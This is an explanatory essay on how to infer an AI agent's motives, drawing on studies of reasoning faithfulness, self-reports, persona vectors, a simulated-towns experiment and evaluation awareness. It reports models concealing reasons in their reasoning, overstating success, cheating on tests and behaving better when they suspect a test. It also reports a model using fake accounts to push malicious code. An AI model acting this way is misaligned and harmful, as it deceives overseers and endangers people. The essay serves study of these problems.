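In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows how a sycophantic shop agent might give chocolate to a pushy customer and mention only customer loyalty in its reasoning.

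*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a different test, in which researchers deleted single steps from the reasoning of 16 models to see whether the answer changed. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason, deleting a step changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. For many general-purpose models, it hardly ever did. Some of the tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive, were easy enough that a model may not need written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

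Declining to join a cartel takes no calculation, so Sonnet 4.5's remark about ethics may have played no part in its decision. Opus 5.5's reasoning is more trustworthy in the case where it invented a price history for a supplier. It worked out a list of "counter prices" in its reasoning, and it needed some such calculation to produce the numbers, so the reasoning is good evidence of where they came from.

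Models can also reach the same result with very different reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that misrepresented source documents they were supposed to represent faithfully. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and never mention the departure. Someone who read Claude's reasoning without the original instruction might admire its concern for the truth and not realise that it had replaced the assigned task with its own.

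When the models in that study explicitly reasoned towards staying faithful to the source, they almost always did. Promises to users seem less dependable. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes agents that promise to read each file manually but then hand the job to a tool that checks files in batches.

An agent's discreditable reason is usually stronger evidence of its motive than a noble one, because training encourages models to sound ethical. Suppose an observer thinks an agent that declined to collude is equally likely to have acted from ethics or from fear. An ethical agent would cite ethics 90% of the time and the risk of punishment 5% of the time. A fearful agent would cite ethics 60% of the time, because it has learned to, and risk 40% of the time. If the agent cites ethics, the chance that it acted from ethics rises only from 50% to 60%. If it cites risk, that chance falls to about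 11%. With these invented figures, Opus 4.8's reasoning would be strong evidence against an ethical motive, while Sonnet 4.5's would be only slight evidence for one.

Researchers can also test a stated reason by changing the factor that the model's reasoning called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes, as *Position* (2026) describes. Andon could test Opus 4.8 by removing the reporting tool and stating that no penalties exist. If the model then colluded far more often, fear was probably a real motive. If Sonnet 4.5 kept declining under the same conditions, its remark about ethics would be more credible.

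### Asking a model about itself

If an observer instead asked the agent whether it is generous, the agent would probably say yes. *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models rate themselves as kind and well-behaved.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine sets of behavioural tests to find out whether such answers are about the particular model giving them. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers asked models to predict their own rates and compared the predictions with several alternatives. The nine models tested, three of them in two versions, included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions tracked the model's behaviour perfectly, and 0 means they did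 not track it at all.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
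| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models could partly predict how AI agents behave, but could hardly predict how they differed from one another. The largest models were no better at describing themselves than the small ones. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. In some tests, the models saw only the opening of a long task, so their poor predictions may partly reflect how hard such tasks are to forecast. Even so, a shop owner who wants to know how often an agent gives in to pressure will probably learn more from tests of other models than from asking the agent.

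Models' answers to personality questionnaires may fail to match their behavior because the questionnaires were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore uses 300 new questions about things language models do, such as refusing too readily and adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave each question to each of 25 models 30 times and collected 2,500 samples of their ordinary replies. AI judges rated all of these replies, and 151 people rated some of them.

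The models' self-descriptions were consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it much more guarded. The models did somewhat better at judging how wordy they were. On responsiveness, a broad measure of being a good assistant, self-descriptions agreed with the AI judges (0.53) much more than with people (0.18). If an operator checks an agent's account of itself by asking another AI, that AI may therefore confirm an account that people would disagree with.

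Models can sometimes report accurately on what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained models to give particular weights to the features of each option, then asked them what the weights were. The models' reports were about as accurate as people's reports of their own weights in similar studies. Further training in such reports also made the models more accurate about weights that the researchers had not taught them. But this ability may develop late. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models became good at a decision long before they could accurately report how they made it, and that accurate reports then emerged suddenly.

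Researchers disagree about whether accurate reports of this kind amount to introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an Anthropic experiment in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had planted a concept in their internal activity. They ran a version on four open models and added cases where only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in those cases too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude model, but argue that current evidence is not enough to show that models monitor their own internal states.

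The accuracy of an agent's self-reports matters more for predicting its behaviour than whether they come from introspection. If an agent correctly reports that it gives in after the third request, the operator can use that information even if the agent only learned it as a fact about itself. But most models have not been shown to make such reports reliably.

### Finding a trait inside the model

Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's internal activity, without relying on what it writes about itself. At each stage of processing, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers. In *Persona Vectors* (Anthropic, 2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for patterns in these numbers that track sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up.

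To find the pattern for sycophancy, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions to flatter the user and under instructions not to. They averaged its internal activity, h, over the sycophantic answers and over the others, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average h in sycophantic answers − average h in other answers

The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal activity that they called a persona vector. While the model was writing, they changed its activity from h to h + αv. Positive values of α made the answers more sycophantic, and negative values made them less so. Strong adjustments could also make the model worse at other tasks.

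The vectors also helped predict what a model was about to do. The strength of the pattern just before an answer correlated at 0.75–0.83 with how strongly the answer showed the trait. Most of this correlation came from differences between system prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait, and it was weaker among similar prompts. The method might therefore easily detect that a company had told its agent to flatter people, but have more trouble predicting which customer would talk an ordinary shop agent into a discount.

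These experiments establish that the pattern affects behaviour, which the model's own account of itself cannot do, but they do not establish a motive. The researchers chose the traits and identified examples by how the answers looked, so the sycophancy vector captures whatever distinguished flattering answers from others. That might be a tendency to please people, or the model's understanding of an instruction to act like a flatterer.

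Suppose the shop's owner weakens this pattern and the free chocolates stop. Sycophancy may have caused the gifts, but weakening the pattern may also have made the agent less willing to grant any request. The owner should check whether the agent still returns money to a customer who has overpaid without noticing. If it does, its concern for customers has survived, and the gifts look more like attempts to please.

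In later work, published in 2025, Daniel Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user. They could strengthen or weaken each without much effect on the others. An observer might one day use such directions to tell whether an agent that agreed with a customer was flattering her or agreeing because she was right. Agreement about facts is much simpler to judge than a gift, because researchers know which answers are correct, while nobody has a comparable answer key for whether giving away a free chocolate was kind.

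*The Assistant Axis* maps the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles. That activity varied most with how closely a role resembled the usual helpful assistant. Some conversations, especially emotional ones, moved the models away from this default character, and limiting that movement made them less likely to give harmful replies.

In Anthropic's audits of new models, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity now reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores internal states from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's suspicion that it was being tested reached that score in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion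 changed the model's behaviour. The same objection would apply to a score for kindness. To show that concern for a customer motivated the agent, researchers would need to remove the concern and find that the agent no longer helped her.

### Whether models have dispositions at all

Some researchers doubt that there is any lasting character for these methods to find. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role that the text suggests. Their example was the game of twenty questions, in which an honest player picks an object at the start and sticks to it. When a model plays, its final answer may name a different object each time someone regenerates it, each consistent with the model's earlier replies, because the model never picked one at the start.

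On the role-play view, when Sonnet 4.5 wrote about integrity it was continuing the story of an honest shopkeeper, and another run might have continued it differently. Lynch and colleagues' fraud simulation gives this view some support, because GPT-5.5 behaved very differently from run to run from the same starting situation. The view also explains why Blandfort and Pawar's models described AI agents in general when asked about themselves, since they may all have been playing a similar AI assistant, though poor self-knowledge would explain that equally well.

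Other researchers think training gives a model a fairly stable character. In Marks and colleagues' account, the model is still simulating a character, the Assistant, but an actor who has played the same part for years may be as predictable as someone who is not acting. The experiments on resistance to retraining support this view. Claude 3 Opus behaved very differently from other models given similar text, which would be surprising if every model simply played the part the text suggested.

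*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that a prompt cannot always replace what training has instilled. The researchers told 12 models to adopt an agreeable persona, and the models then rated themselves much more agreeable. But when a user disagreed with them about a moral dilemma, they were no more likely to change their answers than they were without the persona. If a prompt were enough to give a model a new character, the agreeable models should probably have given in more often. A defender of the role-play view could reply that agreeable people can hold firm moral opinions, or that a short instruction was too weak to displace the usual assistant. The models were also early ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

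A third view is that words such as "generous" only summarise what an agent has done. David Buss and Kenneth Craik defended a similar account of human personality in 1983. On their account, calling someone generous means that he has performed many generous acts over some period. They did not treat the trait as a hidden cause of those acts. The advantage of this view is that nobody has to go beyond the evidence. If an agent has returned nine overpayments out of ten, the company can report that figure without deciding whether the agent cares about customers or is playing a character who does.

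These views lead to different expectations when an operator changes the agent's instructions, for example when the shop's owner replaces a prompt describing a friendly shopkeeper with one describing a ruthless trader.

| View | What it predicts under the new prompt | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays whatever role the text suggests | The agent becomes ruthless, much like other capable models given the same prompt | Models keep different habits from before, even when the prompt clearly calls for something else |
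| Training gives the model a stable character | The agent bargains harder but keeps some habits, such as returning overpayments | The old habits disappear as soon as the role changes |
| Talk of character only summarises behaviour | Nothing definite until someone observes the agent under the new prompt | Knowing about an internal cause allows accurate predictions that past behaviour alone does not |

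The persona vector experiments are a problem for the summary view. When researchers change one pattern of internal activity and a model becomes more flattering across many different questions, its flattering answers seem to have a common cause, which a list of past acts leaves out. The experiments do not show whether the model is playing a role or has a trained character, because a prompt and further training can both shift its internal activity along the same direction.

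Part of the disagreement may come from looking for one answer that covers every kind of behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each model's behaviour across situations was specific to that model. The share was about 4% in tests of knowledge, where models tended to find the same subjects hard, and about 97% in some tests of whether agents followed company policies. These figures depend on which models the researchers compared, and a pattern specific to one model might still vanish under different prompts. The EigenBench comparison did vary the prompts, and the underlying models still accounted for some of the variation.

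The evidence therefore favours a mixed view, in which training gives a model some lasting tendencies and the prompt can strengthen, hide or override many of them. An agent might reliably return overpayments whatever role it is given, yet bargain gently only when it is playing a friendly shopkeeper. An observer who has seen it do both under one prompt can't tell which behaviour will continue under a different one.

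## Comparing situations and weighing the explanations

An observer has to see an agent in more than one situation to find out which of its habits will last. Harold Kelley's *Attribution Theory in Social Psychology* (1967) and *The Processes of Causal Attribution* (1973) describe how people make such comparisons. In his covariation model, observers attribute an act to whatever is present when the act occurs and absent when it does not. Kelley thought people did this roughly, like scientists with little training. An operator can do it more carefully with an agent, because software can be put in the same situation many times.

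### Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency

Suppose a human shopkeeper gives one of his customers free chocolate. Consensus is how much other shopkeepers treat her the same way, distinctiveness is how much he reserves this treatment for her, and consistency is how regularly he repeats it. If other shopkeepers charge her, and he gives things to all sorts of people week after week, the cause is probably something about him. If every shopkeeper gives her chocolate and charges everyone else, the cause is probably something about her. If he did it only once, the observer should look for something unusual about that day.

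| Information | How to get it for an agent | What points to the model | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Put other models in the same job, with the same instructions, tools and messages | Other models act differently | Developers may have trained all the models to be helpful, so a real tendency looks like an effect of the situation |
| Distinctiveness | Keep the job the same and change who needs or wants something | The agent treats different people alike | An agent that never notices who needs help also treats people alike |
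| Consistency | Run the same situation many times from the start | The agent does the same thing nearly every time | An error in the agent's notes may recur in every run |

Kelley's pattern for a trait needs adjusting when the trait is kindness. An agent that gives chocolate to everyone shows low distinctiveness, but it may have lost track of its costs. An agent that cares about people should treat a customer in difficulty differently from a cheerful one, but whether a customer is about to post a review should make no difference. The observer therefore has to decide in advance which differences between people should matter.

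People tend to neglect consensus. In 1972 Leslie McArthur gave participants short descriptions of an event with all three kinds of information, and consensus influenced their explanations least. Readers of a transcript probably make the same mistake, since they rarely ask what another model would have done with the same customer. But consensus only shows whether an agent is unusual, and a tendency that every model shares is still a disposition.

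### Copies are not independent witnesses

If a hundred copies of one model all give away chocolate, the observer learns that the model is consistent, but little about whether other models would do the same. The copies share their training, so they also share the mistakes it produced.

Statisticians can estimate how much evidence such agreement provides. If every pair of n observations has correlation r, their average is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent observations and a hundred to just under 2, and the total can never exceed 2 however many copies are added. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real correlation depends on the behaviour, but adding copies helps much less than adding different models.

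Different models aren't fully independent. Developers train them on much of the same text, and some train their models partly on the output of other models. If five models from five companies all comfort an unhappy customer, they may have learned to do so from the same stories about decent shopkeepers.

### Five towns, four models

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a startup that sells AI agents to businesses, published *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a large comparison of models in five simulated towns with ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mix. The towns had the same starting conditions and ten roles, including an engineer, a scientist and a conflict mediator. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, intimidating and setting fires. They also had to earn energy to stay alive. The simulation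 was due to last 15 days.

| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened to the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | All survived |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven died |

The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was much higher because its town lasted 15 days, while Grok's lasted about four. Crime in the Grok town was low for two days and then rose suddenly (alphai.cz, 2026), while Gemini's total was still climbing when the simulation stopped.

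The experiment also does not seem to define "crime", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*, which guesses that it means breaking the town's rules. If so, the count of zero in Claude's town shows that the agents obeyed the rules. Those rules forbade theft and violence, so agents that only wanted to follow instructions would have produced the same count as agents that cared about their neighbours. Emergence AI could separate these explanations by removing the ban on theft in one town and seeing whether the Claude agents still did not steal.

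GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, which shows how a lack of skill can produce a clean record. They did not do what they needed to survive, and according to Gizmodo they made only two proposals for governing the town. Claude's agents survived the whole simulation and took part in politics, so inactivity cannot explain their record.

### Why did Claude's town stay peaceful?

Consensus was low, because Gemini and Grok agents committed many crimes under the same rules. This suggests that the cause was something about Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than the town. But the models also differed in capability. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini were among their developers' smaller, cheaper models, while Sonnet was mid-range. A fairer comparison would have used models of similar ability.

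The mixed town provides some evidence on distinctiveness. Claude agents committed crimes there, and Emergence AI reports that they turned to intimidation and theft. Their good conduct therefore depended partly on their neighbours. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn bad norms from others, but the agents may also have been retaliating, or competing for energy with agents that stole. How much this counts against Claude depends on how many of the 352 crimes its agents committed and what provoked them. The researchers could test this further by placing one Claude agent among nine peaceful agents from another developer, and then among nine violent ones. If it stole only among the violent agents, the likely cause would be their violence and not just the presence of unfamiliar models.

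Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports figures from one representative run. The numbers varied between runs, but each town's general behaviour did not. A handful of runs still leaves a lot of uncertainty. For example, even if five Claude towns had all been peaceful, a model whose towns turned violent 45% of the time would produce the same result about one time in 20.

Claude's agents also cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI compares this to a rubber stamp, with many votes but hardly any dissent. By Gizmodo's account, 37% of proposals in the mixed town failed. The near-unanimity in Claude's town could mean that the proposals were good or that the agents were reluctant to disagree. Copies of one model would also tend to reach the same opinion even if each thought carefully, so a 98% vote among them is weaker support than the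 same vote among ten different people. Researchers could test the agents by proposing something plainly unfair, such as giving one agent's energy to another for no reason. If the agents approved that too, the peace in their town might have come from the same readiness to go along with others, and a persuasive troublemaker could have ended it.

Emergence AI says its results illustrate what the platform can measure and are not causal claims about the models. In *Emergence World*, aigovernancelead adds that the company designed the incentives, each town had only ten agents, and no outsider had yet audited the experiment. Gizmodo points out that the company also sells the kind of safety system it recommends in response to the results.

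### From crime counts to characters

Many commentators went further than Emergence AI. Gadget Review's *AI Models Ran A Simulated Society* put the results under the heading "When Models Reveal Their True Colors" and compared Claude to a "seasoned diplomat". The headline of Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), in Fortune, called Claude "the safest". That fairly summarises the single-model towns but doesn't cover the mixed town, where Claude agents broke the law. Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, described Gemini's town as part hippie colony and part den of robbers, and suspected mafia-like structures. But organised crime requires cooperation, and 683 crimes could equally come from ten agents acting alone.

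Readers seem to have taken Grok's result as confirmation of its reputation. alphai.cz quotes a Reddit user who called the town's fate "On-brand", and Gizmodo introduced the model as one known for lacking guardrails. If the Claude and Grok results had been reversed, the same readers might have examined the experiment's design more closely. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* mentions the claim in a viral video that Grok "killed everyone". The deaths alone do not establish that, because everyone also died in GPT-5-mini's town, where there was hardly any crime.

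Some descriptions were more favorable than the figures justified. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, credits both Claude and Gemini with having "maintained order". Gemini's agents survived, but they committed more crimes than any other model's agents.

A single dramatic act can be even more misleading. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after government and personal relationships in its town had broken down. In its diary, it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Someone could read the vote as a noble sacrifice, or as a model completing a tragic story the way such stories usually end. There is no evidence of consensus or consistency to support either reading, because the event happened only once. The researchers could repeatedly restart the simulation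 from shortly before the vote, running Mira on the same model and then on others, and count how often it votes to remove itself.

### When the agent suspects a test

All such comparisons become less reliable if the agent recognises that it may be in a test, because this recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change how it behaves. It may appear in what the model writes, or only in its internal activity. An agent that behaves well in twenty reruns may have recognised the test every time, and other models may look worse only because they were slower to notice. Changing the customer can also reveal the test if the new customer does something real customers rarely do, such as insisting on hazelnut chocolate despite a nut allergy.

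The effect can be large. In November 2026, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding only one line to the start of the prompt cut the model's cheating from 34% to 7%: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

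peralice called the work very tentative, having done it in a couple of days and tested the line in only one environment because the runs were expensive. The post's original title called the model "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment raised doubts. The line itself was also much more blatant than any clue in an ordinary test.

Even so, peralice had other reasons to doubt Fable 5.2's honesty. The model cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, but it then cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap. In some of the honeypots it had also misdescribed its solutions, giving slightly different numbers from those in its code. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 was about as dishonest as Opus 5.5 in general and had mainly become better at avoiding recognisable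 traps.

The added line may have worked as an instruction as well as a clue. A model told that its behaviour is being measured may infer that it should behave well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that explicit instructions against cheating, with a warning that cheats would fail, reduced cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models. That drop is about as large as Fable 5.2's, and it didn't require the models to discover that they were in a test. To separate the two effects, peralice could test one line that asks for honest work without mentioning a benchmark, and another that mentions a benchmark for speed. If only the line about honesty reduced cheating, the model was probably responding to what people wanted from it.

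Models often suspect they are being tested even when no one has told them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the model's good conduct was put on for the test.

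An agent may also have considered that it is being tested without ever mentioning it. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Wondering whether a customer is real takes far less thought than solving such problems, so an agent could do it without writing anything down.

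### Good and bad conduct in a suspected test

When a model suspects a test, its good conduct loses more value as evidence than its bad conduct does. *AutoHoney*, from Google DeepMind, placed opportunities for sabotage in real software projects and found that models usually schemed less when they recognised a test, with notable exceptions. A model that behaves badly even when it thinks it is being watched would probably behave at least as badly in private, unless it misbehaves because it believes nobody can get hurt.

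Models do sometimes excuse bad behaviour by saying they thought the situation was simulated, and this excuse is not always sincere. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during an AISI cybersecurity test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

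Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. It could be improved training or a greater awareness of being evaluated. An observer who assumes that every well-behaved model is behaving well only because it is being tested will miss real improvements, since a model that treats people well everywhere will also treat them well in tests.

Records of ordinary work can help, because an agent has less reason to suspect a test when the work is real. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. A shop could search a year of its accounts for customers who paid twice without noticing, and check how often the agent returned the money. But nobody has matched the cases in such records. For example, the agent may have returned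 money mainly to regular customers, and the shop would have to check whether they were also the most likely to complain.

### A calculation with three explanations

Once an observer has several results, Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them. For each explanation, multiply its starting probability by how likely the result would be if that explanation were true. Then divide each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

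P(explanation | result) = P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) / total of these products

Suppose a shop owner has watched the agent give away chocolate and has ruled out that anyone instructed it to. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the main cause is care for customers, a 40% chance that it is sycophancy and a 40% chance that it is incompetence. The figures here are invented.

The agent gives away another bar to a customer who asks for one. The owner thinks this was equally likely under all three explanations, so her probabilities stay at 20%, 40% and 40%. Fifty more gifts like this one wouldn't change them either.

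She then looks for a case where the agent could help without being asked and without anyone noticing. A customer has paid twice, doesn't know it and is no longer in contact with the shop. The owner estimates that a caring agent would return the money 80% of the time, and a sycophantic or incompetent one 20% of the time. The agent returns it. Multiplying these estimates by her previous probabilities gives 0.16 for care and 0.08 for each of the others, so the probability of care rises to 50%.

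Next she displays each item's cost beside its price and watches whether the agent keeps helping customers in need. She estimates that a caring agent would continue 70% of the time. A sycophantic agent might continue 40% of the time, because people in need often ask for help, and an agent that had misunderstood the costs would continue only 10% of the time. The agent continues, which raises the probability that it cares to about 74%. This inference uses what Kelley called augmentation, in which observers infer a stronger reason for an act when someone does it despite a known cost.

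| Result | Care | Sycophancy | Incompetence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Gives chocolate to someone who asks | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Returns an overpayment that nobody will notice | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Keeps helping people in need once costs are clear | 74% | 21% | 5% |

If the agent had kept the overpayment instead, the likelihoods would have been 0.2 for care and 0.8 for each of the other explanations. The probability of care would have fallen from 20% to about 6%, with the others at 47% each. Passing the cost test after that failure would raise care only to about 15%, because sycophancy could also explain the continued help.

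Multiplying the likelihoods in this way assumes that the results are independent once the cause is known. For example, if the owner knew that the agent was sycophantic, the result of the overpayment test should not change what she expected from the cost test. Near-duplicate tests violate this assumption. If she repeats the overpayment test on another account, and the agent always treats the two accounts alike, she learns nothing new from the second result. The probability of care should stay at 50%, but treating the second result as independent would raise it to 80%. Running the test on ten copies of the agent and multiplying ten times would overstate the evidence even more.

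The starting figures matter as well. The next table divides the remaining probability equally between sycophancy and incompetence.

| Starting chance of care | Keeps the overpayment | Returns the overpayment | Also passes the cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 37% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% | 74% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 92% |

Two people can therefore see the same good results and still disagree, although both should become more confident that care is the explanation. How confident they become also depends on how likely they first thought each rival explanation was. If the owner started with care at 20%, sycophancy at 70% and incompetence at 10%, passing both tests would raise care to 66%. If sycophancy started at 10% and incompetence at 70%, care would rise to 84%, because the tests are better at ruling out incompetence than sycophancy.

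The owner could base her starting figure on how often comparable models pass similar tests, and estimate the likelihoods by testing models that researchers have trained to be caring or sycophantic. Such models may exaggerate the trait, so the estimates would be rough.

The likelihoods also change if the agent suspects a test. A sycophantic agent that thinks the owner is checking the accounts might return the overpayment 60% of the time instead of 20%, because it wants to please the owner. With the original starting figures, the returned money would then raise the probability of care only from 20% to 33%, and sycophancy would be the most likely explanation at 50%.

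The calculation can also go wrong if the owner has left out the true explanation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone added an instruction to return overpayments and support customers in need, and that an agent with this instruction would pass each test 90% of the time. If she reduces the other starting probabilities in proportion, passing both tests brings the probability of care to about 58% instead of 74%. The probability of the forgotten instruction rises from 5% to about 22%. She could check whether the instruction exists by reading the agent's current system prompt.
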